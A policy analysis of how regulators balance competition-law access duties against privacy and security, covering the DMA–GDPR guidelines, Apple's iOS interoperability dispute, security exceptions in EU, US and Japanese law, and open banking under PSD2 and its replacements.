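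Joint guidelines help before a dispute starts, and they reach companies that no authority is investigating. Standing forums are less formal. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in 2020 with the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates privacy. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The members share research and plan work together. In a pilot that began in 2024, they also gave joint informal advice to companies whose new products fell under several regulators. The forum has no power to make decisions, so a company that disagrees with one member cannot appeal to the group.

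The EU's counterpart, the High-Level Group for the DMA, brings together the EDPB and networks of other regulators to advise the Commission. It may discuss general questions, such as how the DMA and the GDPR should fit together, but the Commission decision that created it bars it from advising on ongoing investigations. This restriction keeps outsiders away from confidential cases. It also means the group cannot help when a gatekeeper and the Commission disagree about a particular safeguard, so the Commission has to consult data protection authorities separately.

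### Supervising one remedy together

The British authorities went furthest with Google's Privacy Sandbox. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and replace them with new advertising tools built into the browser. These cookies are small files that let advertising companies recognise the same browser on different websites, so removing them would have made such tracking harder. The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 because the change could also strengthen Google, which would keep its own data about users and control the tools its competitors had to use.

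In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google agreed to consider both competition and privacy when designing the tools, and not to design them in a way that favoured its own advertising business. It also had to give the CMA at least 60 days' notice before removing the cookies, so the authority could step in if it still had concerns. An independent trustee monitored compliance. The CMA worked with the ICO throughout, so Google could not easily tell one regulator that the other had demanded a restriction. The ICO advised, but only the CMA could enforce the commitments.

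In July 2024 Google gave up its plan to remove the cookies, and the ICO said it was disappointed. In April 2025 Google also dropped a proposed new prompt asking users to choose. In October 2025 the CMA released Google from the commitments because the change that had worried it was no longer planned, and Google announced that it was retiring most of the new tools.

This was neither a clear success nor a clear failure. The two regulators examined one design against both aims for more than three years, which none of the other methods can offer. They could stop Google from removing the cookies in a way that harmed competitors, but the commitments gave them no power to make Google remove the cookies. Advertisers kept their access, and users did not get the promised protection. Shared supervision works best where a law or order already requires the company to deliver the result.

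### What the joint guidelines would settle

According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, the EDPB began the DMA guidelines alone, and the Commission then asked to take part. The EDPB's *DMA and GDPR* (2025) calls them the first guidelines that the two bodies have prepared together. More than 100 organisations and individuals commented on the October 2025 draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reports that in May a Commission spokesperson still expected the final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December.

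Article 6(4) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to let users install apps and app stores from other companies. The draft's passage on app distribution rejects most of the argument that the GDPR obliges a phone maker to check how every outside app handles personal data. The phone maker and the app developer are normally separate controllers, each responsible for its own use of data, so the phone maker should not dictate how the developer complies with the GDPR.

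The phone maker must protect data that it handles itself. It may, for example, require apps to encrypt their network connections. It may let users refuse an app access to their photos or location, if it offers the same choice for its own apps and treats other companies' apps no more strictly. If several measures would satisfy the GDPR, it should choose the one that interferes least with installing and using other companies' apps. It should keep a full list of its measures, name the legal provision behind each one and explain why nothing less restrictive would work.

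So the GDPR sets the minimum protection, and the DMA guides the choice among the designs that meet it. This is similar to asking whether a less restrictive design would protect users equally well, except that the company must write down its answer. The draft also bears directly on the dispute about Apple's tracking prompt, because it advises gatekeepers not to tell app developers whether to ask for consent or what the request should look like. A gatekeeper that offers a standard form should not make consent harder for developers to collect than it is for its own services.

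CCIA Europe wants gatekeepers to have more discretion. It argues that a company that has built its platform around public privacy promises should be able to hold outside developers to the same promises where strictly necessary. This argument has some merit, because a user who chose a phone for its privacy may not notice that an app follows different rules. But a gatekeeper writes its own promises, and under CCIA's proposal it could turn them into conditions for its competitors. The draft's approach is safer for competition and relies more on data protection authorities to catch developers who misuse data.

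The draft's most serious omission for AI is Article 6(7), the interoperability duty behind the Commission's Android decision. *Comments on the interplay of the EU DMA and the GDPR* criticises the omission and says the duty raises real privacy issues. The draft has no chapter covering a company that wants to connect an assistant to someone's email. Some of its reasoning about app stores, such as the separate responsibility of each controller, probably carries over, but the draft does not say how much.

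### Guidelines on other laws

On 17 September 2026, the EDPB also adopted final guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms. This time the Commission was not a co-author. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026) asks the authorities under each law to consult each other when a case requires them to examine the other law, partly to avoid double punishment. The consultation on the draft drew 33 responses, and the EDPB (2026) reports that the public authorities that responded wanted legal certainty and no conflicting enforcement.

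Besides their joint guidelines on the AI Act, the EDPB and the Commission are planning guidance on data protection and general competition law, which would cover cases like Meta's that fall outside the DMA. At a stakeholder event on 15 October 2026, the EDPB (2026) asked whether privacy should count in merger reviews, and whether a company's market power should affect whether users' consent counts as free. The Court has already partly answered the second question. Dominance does not by itself make consent invalid, but it is an important factor, and the company must prove that users had a free choice.

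### What cooperation cannot do

Guidelines do not bind the courts, and the DMA draft expressly leaves the case law of the EU courts unchanged. The Commission normally has to explain why if it departs from its own guidelines, which gives companies some protection, but a judge may read the law differently. Google's appeal against the Android decision could lead to a different reading. Users can also bring claims under the GDPR, even if every regulator involved approved the design.

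Guidelines also don't ensure that anyone enforces both laws well. In *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, Bologa (2026) argues that regulators have to examine the consent screens, transfer tools and data flows that companies actually use. For instance, a right to transfer an account is of little use if the transferred account barely works.

A more basic obstacle is that authorities may not be allowed to share information with each other. An investigation file can contain trade secrets and personal data, and officials usually have a legal duty to keep it confidential. German law expressly lets competition and data protection authorities exchange such information, which helped the Bundeskartellamt, but there is no general EU rule of this kind. On 12 November 2026 the EDPB wrote to the Commission about the need for a legal basis for these exchanges. Three weeks later it published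 the final version of its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*, which data protection authorities can use with other regulators. Such an agreement can name contact points and set deadlines, but it cannot release the authorities from a statutory duty of secrecy.

### Separate decisions in the United States

American law has no general counterpart to the EU's duty of sincere cooperation. Courts interpret the statutes, while federal agencies and state attorneys general bring their own cases. If a federal and a state law truly conflict, the federal law prevails. Otherwise a company has to obey both, and no single authority can tell it in advance how to reconcile them.

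The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) combines two roles that the EU separates: it enforces competition law and acts against companies that mislead consumers about privacy. In July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, partly because the company had let app developers obtain data about users' friends. In December 2020 it sued Facebook for monopolisation, alleging among other things that the company had cut off access for apps that might compete with it. The two complaints are compatible, because a company can be careless about the access it gives most developers while shutting out a few potential competitors. But Facebook had to work out for itself which kinds of access would satisfy both.

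Attorneys general from 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam filed a similar suit against Facebook on the same day as the FTC, but Judge James Boasberg dismissed it in June 2021 because they had waited too long. In January 2022 he let most of the FTC's case continue but not its complaint about access, because Facebook had dropped the policy in 2018. Meta won the rest of the case in November 2025. No court decided whether Facebook's restrictions on apps had protected users or only Facebook.

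## Writing a security exception into an access duty

An authority settling a dispute between access and security has to work from the words of the law. Most access duties include an exception that lets a company limit or refuse access to protect something else, and the wording of that exception determines which arguments the company can use later. Suppose a phone maker fears that a watch company will misuse phone users' messages. The phone maker can argue for refusing access on that ground if the exception covers privacy, but not if it covers only the phone's operating system.

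Whoever drafts a security exception has to decide which interests it protects, how great the need must be, who has to prove that need and who reviews the company's decision. The table compares these choices in four laws. The DMA and the Data Act are EU laws. The third is the American rule against blocking health information, which binds hospitals, software developers and the networks that exchange patient records. The fourth is Japan's smartphone competition law, which took full effect on 18 December 2025 and binds Apple and Google.

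| Clause | What it protects | Standard | Who must prove it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA Article 6(4), outside apps and app stores | Integrity of the hardware and operating system; also users' security, through settings that are not the default | Strictly necessary and proportionate | Gatekeeper | European Commission, then EU courts |
| DMA Article 6(7), operating system features | Integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features | Strictly necessary and proportionate | Gatekeeper | European Commission, then EU courts |
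| DMA Article 7, messaging services | Integrity, security and privacy of the service | Strictly necessary and proportionate | Gatekeeper | European Commission, then EU courts |
| DMA Article 8(1), all access duties | Interests protected by data protection, cybersecurity, consumer and product safety law | No right to refuse; access must comply with those laws | Gatekeeper | European Commission, alongside the authorities for those laws |
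| DMA Article 9 | Economic viability of the gatekeeper's EU operations | Danger from exceptional circumstances beyond its control | Gatekeeper | European Commission, in advance |
| DMA Article 10 | Public health and public security | Exemption justified on one of these grounds | Gatekeeper, if it makes the request | European Commission, in advance |
| Data Act Article 4, security | Health, safety and security of people | Sharing could undermine the product's legal security requirements and cause serious harm | Company holding the data | National authority, dispute settlement body or court |
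| Data Act Article 4, trade secrets | Confidentiality of trade secrets | Safeguards first; outright refusal only if serious economic damage is highly likely despite them | Company holding the data | National authority, dispute settlement body or court |
| US rule, 45 CFR 171.202 | Privacy of the person the record describes | One of several defined situations, such as a missing consent that the law requires | Hospital, developer or network | Department of Health and Human Services, then courts |
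| US rule, 45 CFR 171.203 | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information | Tailored to a specific risk and applied consistently, without discrimination | Hospital, developer or network | Department of Health and Human Services, then courts |
| Japan's smartphone law, Article 7 | Cybersecurity, users' information, minors and further aims set by government order | Necessary, and difficult to achieve in another way | Apple or Google, in practice | Japan Fair Trade Commission, then courts |

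Articles 9 and 10 of the DMA can release a gatekeeper from a duty, but the gatekeeper normally has to ask the Commission first. These articles suit emergencies better than disputes over a single product, such as a watch. Under most of the other clauses, the company acts first and a reviewer examines its decision later, often because a competitor has complained. The delay hurts the competitor regardless of who formally has the burden of proof.

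The Data Act reduces this problem slightly by requiring companies to notify the national authority when they refuse to share data, so the authority learns of refusals even when nobody complains. For trade secrets, a company must first try to agree with the user on safeguards, such as confidentiality terms or technical limits on access. It may withhold the data if they cannot agree or if the user breaks the agreement. To refuse despite the safeguards, it must give the user written reasons based on objective evidence.

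The American security exception is the most detailed. A hospital may rely on a written security policy if the policy responds to risks the hospital has assessed and follows recognised standards. Without such a policy, it has to examine the facts of each case and conclude that its measure is necessary and that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access. The privacy exception is just as specific. If a patient's consent form is incomplete, for example, the hospital has to make reasonable efforts to help the patient complete a valid one instead of simply refusing access.

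Japan's law has the longest list of protected interests, but a company that relies on the list must still show that a milder measure would not be enough. How many interests an exception covers and how strict its conditions are are separate choices, although people arguing about "broad" and "narrow" exceptions often treat them as one.

### The iPhone features Apple had to open

The fullest dispute so far about the wording of such a clause is between Apple and the European Commission, over Article 6(7) of the DMA. Apple first tried to meet the duty with a form on which developers requested the features of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, that they wanted to use. It assessed each request separately. Developers could not see in advance which features were available and had no guarantee of a reply, according to *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple* (Kirkwood, 2026). By 31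 August 2024 Apple had received 88 requests. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Carrot of the European Commission’s DMA Enforcement*, Apple was not known to have opened any major feature by then.

The Commission opened two specification proceedings in September 2024 and consulted the public on draft measures that December. It adopted a decision in each on 19 March 2025. One covers nine iOS features that work with connected devices such as watches, headphones and televisions, and the other covers Apple's request process. The Commission did not rule in either decision on whether Apple had broken the law.

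Before the decisions, an Apple Watch could do several things that other watches could not, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision* (2025). It could show pictures in iPhone notifications and let the wearer reply to notifications and choose which apps' notifications appeared. Its connection to the phone was also guaranteed to keep running in the background, so it could fetch the weather overnight. Apple has to give other companies' devices the same abilities.

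The decision also requires Apple to let other devices pair with an iPhone when someone brings them close, as AirPods do, and to let them join Wi-Fi networks saved on the phone. Other headphones must be able to switch automatically between a laptop and an incoming call. Apple must give developers the access they need to build rivals to AirDrop, which sends files to nearby devices, and AirPlay, which sends video to a television. Developers may also use the iPhone's short-range radio chip to load payment details onto a ring or bracelet.

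Apple must make access free, well documented and as effective as its own, without extra steps for the user. When Apple improves one of these features for itself, it must offer the improvement to others. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* page lists 1 June 2026 as the final deadline for notifications and the end of 2026 for background running, file transfers and media casting. One part of audio switching is not due until June 2027.

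For other existing features, developers still have to submit a request. The process decision gives Apple 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to present a project plan. A finished solution must reach users within 24 months. Apple has to explain each refusal to the developer and report it to the Commission. A developer can ask an internal board to review a refusal and then take the dispute to an independent conciliator, whose recommendation is binding only if both sides accept it. Apple pays the conciliation costs of small and medium-sized companies. It must also keep what developers reveal in their requests away from the teams that build its own competing products.

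The Commission accepted the request process reluctantly. In its decision, it warned that a gatekeeper "may have incentives to refuse, delay, or restrict" access for competitors (quoted in Wavesblog's *Biting into better interoperability?*, 2025). It still allowed requests for existing features because Apple had not designed them with outside access in mind, but it expects Apple to build access into new features from the start. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes software anyone may use, study and change, thought this too lenient. It called the final decision a setback and warned that the decision could make restrictive request systems seem normal (FSFE, 2025).

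### What "integrity" covers

Apple told the Commission that opening these features would put users' privacy and security at risk. In the features decision, the Commission replied that Article 6(7) protects only integrity. According to the passages quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the DMA's legislative records show that lawmakers considered cybersecurity and user data protection as possible justifications and rejected them.

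Other provisions of the DMA support this reading. Article 7, on messaging services, expressly lets a gatekeeper protect "integrity, security and privacy". Article 6(4) mentions users' security separately from the integrity of the device. The legislators evidently chose not to mention security or privacy in Article 6(7).

Still, integrity and security overlap. In the DMA's preamble on Article 6(4), integrity includes the design choices that protect a device against unauthorised access. If a rival's watch app could use its connection to install malware on the phone, Apple could clearly act. The Commission's reading matters most when the access is authorised. A watch company that receives messages with the wearer's permission and later sells them to advertisers has not harmed iOS. It may have broken data protection law, but the integrity exception does not give Apple the role of preventing the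 sale.

Apple's *Complying with the DMA* shows how a company might stretch the word "integrity". It describes values such as users' control over their data and protection from physical harm as fundamental to "the integrity of our platform". Under that definition, a company could present nearly any objection to an outside product as an integrity objection. The Commission's definition is easier to apply because an outsider can test whether a connection weakens an operating system, but not whether it conflicts with a company's values.

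The same concern with outside checks led the Commission to reject distrust as a justification. A gatekeeper cannot refuse access merely because another company is not the gatekeeper "and therefore cannot be trusted". The Commission considers trust a subjective judgement that only the gatekeeper controls and nobody else can verify. Crofts (2025), in *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’*, likewise notes that the Commission wanted an objective test. Apple may still limit access because of a specific weakness if it can demonstrate the weakness and show that the limit is strictly necessary.

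This is sound but incomplete, because distrust is sometimes based on evidence. A company may have leaked customer data twice in a year, or may ignore reports of flaws in its products, and such facts can be verified. On a fair reading, the decision would let Apple rely on them if they show a danger to iOS, but not if they show only a danger to the wearer's privacy. The Commission later allowed checks on the developers themselves for AI assistants that run on Android, which Wolters Kluwer considers inconsistent with the Commission's position on Apple.

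### Apple's answer

Apple (2025), responding to the Commission's review of the DMA, wrote that the Commission treats Europeans' privacy and security as practically irrelevant. Its main examples were the complete content of a person's notifications and a history of the Wi-Fi networks the person has joined, including the passwords. Apple said other companies could now collect this information, which Apple itself cannot see.

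Notifications can contain a bank's login code, a message from a doctor or the opening lines of an encrypted chat. Apple can pass them from an iPhone to an Apple Watch without reading them on its own servers. Another maker's watch usually relies on a companion app on the phone, and that app could send the text to the maker's servers. The draft measures in the European Commission's *For public consultation in case DMA.100203* (2024) would have given companion apps the full content of all notifications and the data attached to them. The watch maker would then have decided which notifications to pass on and by what route, with a setting for users to choose among apps. That setting would have controlled what appeared on the watch, but not necessarily what the companion app had already received.

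For Wi-Fi, the final decision requires the same user controls and permissions that Apple applies to its own devices. This partly addresses Apple's objection, because users can refuse access. A permission prompt offers less protection to people who send messages to the user, because it doesn't give them a choice.

Apple wants the EU to repeal or completely rewrite Article 6(7) or, failing that, to add a general proportionality test that would require the Commission to consider users' safety, security and privacy. It also wants the Commission to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity agencies whenever a measure could affect those interests. Involving the agencies is a modest change that would help even if the exception stayed as it is. Repeal would remove the access along with the risk, and it would benefit Apple's own watch.

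EFF, an American digital rights group that supports the DMA, takes a position between the two. It calls Apple's security argument self-serving but "not entirely without merit", and it asks European courts to take the concern seriously without letting Apple use it as a pretext. EFF believes Apple can open iOS safely, but that this takes longer because Apple did not plan for outside access.

### What the courts have decided

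Apple has challenged Article 6(7) in court twice, first as part of its case against the September 2023 decision that designated it as a gatekeeper. At the hearing in October 2025, Apple's lawyer said the DMA imposed "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens", as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Attacks EU Crackdown in Digital Law's Biggest Court Test* (2025) reports. Apple argued that connecting iPhones to unvetted devices could weaken users' security and infringe its property rights. According to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court*, the Commission's lawyer replied that Apple alone controlled access to its "walled garden", which let it earn excessive profits in neighbouring markets.

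The General Court (2026), the EU's second-highest court, dismissed the challenge on 8 July. It held the objection to Article 6(7) inadmissible, so it did not decide whether the article is proportionate or violates Apple's rights. A company that challenges an EU decision may also argue that a general law is invalid, but only if that law is the decision's legal basis or has a direct legal connection with it. The Commission based the designation decision on Article 3 of the DMA, which sets out who counts as a gatekeeper. It did not use Article 6(7) in its reasoning, and that article applies only after designation.

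Apple objected that this would leave it without effective judicial protection, because it could challenge Article 6(7) only after being found to have broken it. The Court rejected this argument. Apple had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) press release.

EFF welcomed the judgment as a substantive win for developers and users. That is right about Apple's designation, which stands, but not about the interoperability duty. FSFE had intervened on the Commission's side, but its *Legal Corner* (2026) is more accurate. It acknowledges that the Court did not rule on the substance of Article 6(7), and reports that developers still face uncertainty, delays and refusals when they ask Apple for access.

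Apple's second attempt is pending. iClarified's *Apple Appeals EU Order Requiring iOS Interoperability* (2025) dates the filing to 30 May 2025, and MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) lists two actions, T-354/25 and T-359/25. T-359/25 concerns the request process. In May 2026 the General Court allowed FSFE to intervene in support of the Commission, and FSFE's *DMA* (2026) listed FSFE's written statement as the next step.

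Kirkwood sets out Apple's arguments in Case T-359/25. If the Court agreed that Article 6(7) violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the duty itself would be at risk. If it agreed only that the Commission exceeded its powers or misread the article, it could annul some or all of the required procedures, but the duty would survive. The Commission denies that its measures expose Apple's intellectual property, because none of them lets developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code.

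The July judgment may have made it easier for Apple to get a ruling on the Charter. The specification decisions implement Article 6(7), so Apple can much more easily show the direct legal connection that was missing from the designation case. The meaning of "integrity" is more likely to come up in T-354/25, because the Commission defined it in the features decision. Meanwhile, Apple must carry out both decisions. It complains that a judgment several years later will come too late to undo the changes, but the same delay would hurt developers if the measures were suspended.

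### One request under four laws

A small watch company might ask for the full text of every notification on its customers' iPhones so that wearers can read and answer messages from their wrists. It would probably get the text under the DMA, and might get it with conditions in Japan. The request would mostly fail under the Data Act and the American health rule because it falls outside what those laws cover.

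Under Article 6(7) of the DMA, the watch company is entitled to the notification features the Apple Watch has. Apple could block a companion app that tampered with iOS. It could not refuse access on the ground that notifications contain bank codes and private messages, because those are privacy concerns, for which the watch company is responsible under the GDPR. Article 8(1) also requires Apple to provide the access lawfully, for instance over a properly secured connection. In the same dispute between two messaging services under Article 7, the gatekeeper could cite privacy directly.

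A developer who wants an AI assistant to read notifications could also rely on Article 6(7), provided Apple's own services use the same feature. But the features decision covers connected devices, which settles the question only for the watch company. The developer of an assistant that runs on the phone would have to go through the request process and might wait up to two years for an answer.

Japan's law would let Apple make its privacy argument openly. The watch company would claim access through its companion app, since the duty protects companies that provide apps. Apple could cite the protection of users' information, but would have to show that refusing was necessary and that other measures would hardly work. An outright refusal looks difficult to defend because Apple could let users choose which apps share notifications. A narrower condition, such as withholding login codes or keeping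 message text off the watch company's servers, would be easier to defend. The Japan Fair Trade Commission would decide whether Apple had gone too far.

A phone can be a connected product under the Data Act, but the law's preamble excludes content that people record, send or display. A friend's message would therefore almost certainly fall outside the duty, though the user might still obtain battery or sensor readings. Apple would not need the security exception to withhold the message. It would struggle to meet that exception anyway, because reading a message on a watch rarely endangers anyone's health or safety. The message is also not Apple's trade secret.

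The American rule does not bind Apple merely because Apple makes the phone. The rule becomes relevant if a hospital's app sends a notification announcing a test result. The patient could then use the watch company's app to request the result from the hospital. The hospital could withhold it if a legally required consent was missing, or if the connection created a specific security risk that no milder measure would solve. It could not refuse the app simply because it had not vetted the company. When the health department issued the rule in 2020, it explained that such vetting is generally unnecessary for apps that patients choose and may itself count as blocking. The hospital may give the patient accurate, even-handed warnings about the app's privacy practices.

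The American health department and the European Commission took a similar view of distrust, although the American rule lists privacy as a valid ground and Article 6(7) does not. The two EU laws lead to opposite results for the same message because they define the duty differently. Excluding a type of data from the duty is more predictable than writing an exception for it, but it also denies access to requesters with excellent safeguards.

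### How broad an exception should be

A broad exception gives a company more reasons to refuse access, and the company usually knows far more about its system than the competitor asking for it. Suppose Apple could refuse to share iOS notifications with a watch company whenever access might affect privacy. Almost any notification contains personal information, so the watch company would have to show that its product was safe without being able to inspect iOS. American health care had this problem before the current rule. In a 2015 report to Congress, the health department's technology office described providers and software companies that cited privacy law to refuse exchanges of information that the law allowed.

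A narrow exception limits that tactic but can leave a real danger unaddressed. For example, a watch company might store its customers' notifications on a badly protected server. Apple could not cite integrity, because nothing would be wrong with the connection to iOS. A data protection authority could order the company to fix the server, but it might learn of the problem only after a leak and might struggle to act against a company with no office in Europe. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, criticises the exception as exceedingly narrow for a system as tightly integrated as iOS. It has a point about this gap, although a wider exception would also help Apple keep competitors out.

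One way to close the gap is to have someone other than the gatekeeper check outside products. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of European free-market think tanks, proposes open access for ordinary apps and deeper access only for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. This would replace Apple's opinion of a company with a public standard. But most of that Act does not apply yet, and it lets the makers of most products assess their own compliance, which would give Apple and others little evidence of whether a company's servers are well protected. CEPA's *Making Interoperability Work* would instead guarantee outside companies equivalent functions but not the same internal privileges, so fewer cases would need an exception.

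Legislators writing a new duty would do better to name security and privacy explicitly as grounds for an exception and make the test strict. Open Web Advocacy's *Balancing security and fair competition* argues that gatekeepers should use less restrictive security measures where possible, and the American and Japanese texts make a similar idea a condition of the exception. Another condition should be that the company treats its own products the same way where the risk is the same. Under those conditions, a privacy exception would let Apple ask for login codes to be left out of notifications, but not reserve notifications for its own watch.

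Strict conditions work only if somebody enforces them promptly. The American rule took effect in April 2021, but the health department's inspector general could not fine software developers for breaking it until September 2023. Before then, a developer that misused the security exception risked little. If legislators expect slow review, they have more reason to keep the list of protected interests short. They can also require companies to report each refusal at once, as the Data Act does, or to grant limited access during the dispute.

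The Commission has the better reading of Article 6(7) as it stands. A gatekeeper with a genuine privacy concern should therefore raise it under Article 8(1) rather than present it as a threat to integrity. It should show which part of the GDPR a particular form of access would breach, because the Commission cannot dismiss that argument as distrust.

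## Building access that keeps existing protections

A company needs a security exception less if it can open its system without weakening the protection. Doing so costs money and can make the system less convenient, but the remaining tension between openness and security can be managed without a regulator having to choose between them. Banks, Microsoft and WhatsApp have each had to look for such a design, with mixed results.

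### How banks opened customers' accounts

Open banking lets customers share their bank data with another company or make payments through that company. Before Europe regulated the practice, the company often asked for the customer's online banking password, and its software logged in as the customer and copied what was on the page. This method, called screen scraping, needed no help from the bank. But the company could see every account the customer could see, the bank could not easily tell the company from a thief, and the customer could be sure of shutting the company out only by changing the password.

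Many banks forbade customers to share their login details. In 2016 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that German banks' terms broke competition law by imposing this rule, because it kept out independent payment services and was not a necessary part of a consistent security plan. Sharing passwords was risky, but the ban gave customers no safer way to use those services.

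The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required banks to give two kinds of regulated company access to customers' accounts from January 2018. An account information service reads balances and transactions, for instance for a budgeting app. A payment initiation service makes a transfer from the customer's account, for instance at an online shop's checkout. If the customer agrees, the bank has to give either service access without a contract. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, notes that without a contract, banks could not in practice charge for access.

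PSD2 left the technical details to the European Banking Authority (EBA), whose 2017 draft would have ended screen scraping. Banks would build dedicated interfaces for other companies' software, and third parties would have to use them. Financial start-ups objected that a bank controlling the only means of access could keep it slow or broken. The banks replied that screen scraping was insecure and that continuing to allow it would make them pay for two systems.

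The final rules, which applied from September 2019, were a compromise. If a bank's dedicated interface failed, the bank had to let third parties use its customer login page, provided they identified themselves. A national authority could exempt a bank from this duty if its interface worked well enough. This gave banks a financial reason to build a good interface, which was a smarter approach than simply ordering them to build one.

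In a typical connection, someone setting up a budgeting app picks their bank from a list. The app sends them to the bank's own website or app to log in, so the budgeting app never receives their password. The bank then gives the budgeting app a token, a long code that stands for this one permission. With each request for data, the app sends the token and a certificate showing which company the app belongs to. The bank can refuse requests for accounts the customer chose not to share, and it can cut off one app without affecting the others.

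### Logging in again every 90 days

PSD2 also introduced strong customer authentication, which requires customers to give at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). When they approve an online payment, the approval is valid only for that amount and payee.

PayTechLaw's *Revised regulatory technical standards on strong customer authentication* explains that PSD2 required this check every time customers looked at their account, even through a third party. A budgeting app that updates overnight would hardly be practical if its users had to approve each update. The EBA therefore allowed banks to skip the check when a third party read only the balance and recent transactions. The customer still had to pass it at the first access and at least every 90 days after that.

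Banks did not have to use this exemption, and some kept asking customers to log in more often than every 90 days. EBA (2021) found that the way some banks applied the exemption had harmed account information services. Even logging in every 90 days was a nuisance, because a customer with accounts at four banks had to log in to all four again.

Many customers dropped out when they had to re-authenticate. According to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement*, one trade association told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that third parties were losing around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark. Credit Connect's *FCA to scrap 90-day open banking rule* (2021) puts the loss above 50%. Neither figure measures how many of these customers had lost interest in the service, in which case the check worked as intended.

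Even at the lower estimates, losses compound quickly. A service that lost 30% of its customers at every renewal would keep about 24% of them after a year with 90-day renewals and 49% with 180-day renewals. Actual losses probably shrink over time, since the least committed customers leave first.

EBA (2022) proposed making the authentication exemption mandatory for banks, and the EU extended the interval between authentications from 90 to 180 days (CMS, *EBA*, 2022). The change took effect in July 2023. Banks may still ask for authentication earlier if they have objective grounds to suspect unauthorised access or fraud.

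The UK kept the 90-day interval but made the third party, rather than the bank, responsible for checking with the customer. Since March 2022, a British bank has needed to authenticate the customer only when a third party first connects. After that, the third party asks the customer every 90 days to reconfirm their consent (OBIE, *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules*, 2021), which the customer can do without going back to the bank. Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* notes that the exemption from repeat authentication was optional for British banks, though the FCA strongly encouraged it and said it might make it mandatory. Open Banking UK's *New SCA (Art 10A and Art 36(6)) changes* warned that some customers might have to keep logging in until their bank was ready.

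| Rules | Who asks the customer | How often | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original EU and UK rules | Bank | At least every 90 days | Passes the bank's strong authentication |
| UK since 2022 | Third party | Every 90 days | Reconfirms consent |
| EU since July 2023 | Bank | Every 180 days | Passes the bank's strong authentication |
| EU replacement law | Third party | At the first use after 180 days | Passes strong authentication, using the third party's method or the bank's |

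A fresh login checks that the person is still the account holder, while the reconfirmation used in Britain checks that the customer still wants the service. Reconfirmation protects less well against someone who has stolen an unlocked phone, and it relies on a company with an interest in keeping the customer. But the connection can only read data. A thief could use it to learn where the victim shops and what they earn, which is harmful, but not to move money. The UK still generally requires strong authentication for payments.

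### Adoption and fraud

Open banking has grown quickly in the UK, where the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to adopt a common technical standard. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standard, counted about 7 million users in early 2023 and 15 million in July 2025. The change to the 90-day rule probably helped, but so did the growth of open banking payments, which the rule never affected. The Council admits that a lack of data makes it hard to measure effectively how many people use open banking in the EU.

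The evidence on fraud supports strong authentication, at least for cards. In August 2024, the EBA and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud rates were about ten times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required. That comparison cannot show whether reading an account for 180 days without a new login is riskier than reading it for 90.

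Authentication also does little to stop fraud in which a criminal persuades someone to make a payment, because the real account holder approves it. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, recorded losses of £450.7 million to this kind of fraud in 2024.

### Replacing the first open-banking rules

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation and a third payment services directive. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation in May by 50 votes to 2. In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected most of the regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in the first half of 2028.

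Third parties will have to use the dedicated interface, and the text bans screen scraping. In return, the interface must work at least as well as the bank's own customer channel and offer the same payment account data. Banks must normally do planned maintenance between midnight and 6 a.m. They must also give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing permissions, and its wording must not discourage them from using competing services.

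The Council's text says that third parties remain "exposed to many unjustified obstacles", even though such obstacles are already banned. For example, a bank could make customers type in their account number by hand or authenticate twice for one payment. These steps look like security measures to an outsider and are hard to challenge one by one. The regulation will therefore list prohibited obstacles. It will also prevent banks from citing fraud or the GDPR as a general reason to restrict access. Banks may restrict access only in individual cases, on verifiable grounds and for a limited time, and they must apply anti-fraud measures equally to their own payment services.

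The United States still has no settled rule for sharing financial data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, entitles consumers to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule to implement it until October 2024. In the meantime, companies relied on passwords and private agreements with banks. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* lists a lack of standardization among the remaining obstacles to open banking. The 2024 rule required banks to share data free of charge through dedicated interfaces, and third parties would have had to renew each customer's authorisation every year.

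Banks sued to stop the rule. In July 2025 the CFPB asked the court to pause the case while it rewrote the rule. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that financial technology companies had pushed for this after some banks announced substantial fees for data. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) then reopened four issues, including fees and who may request data as a consumer's representative. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the old rule in the meantime.

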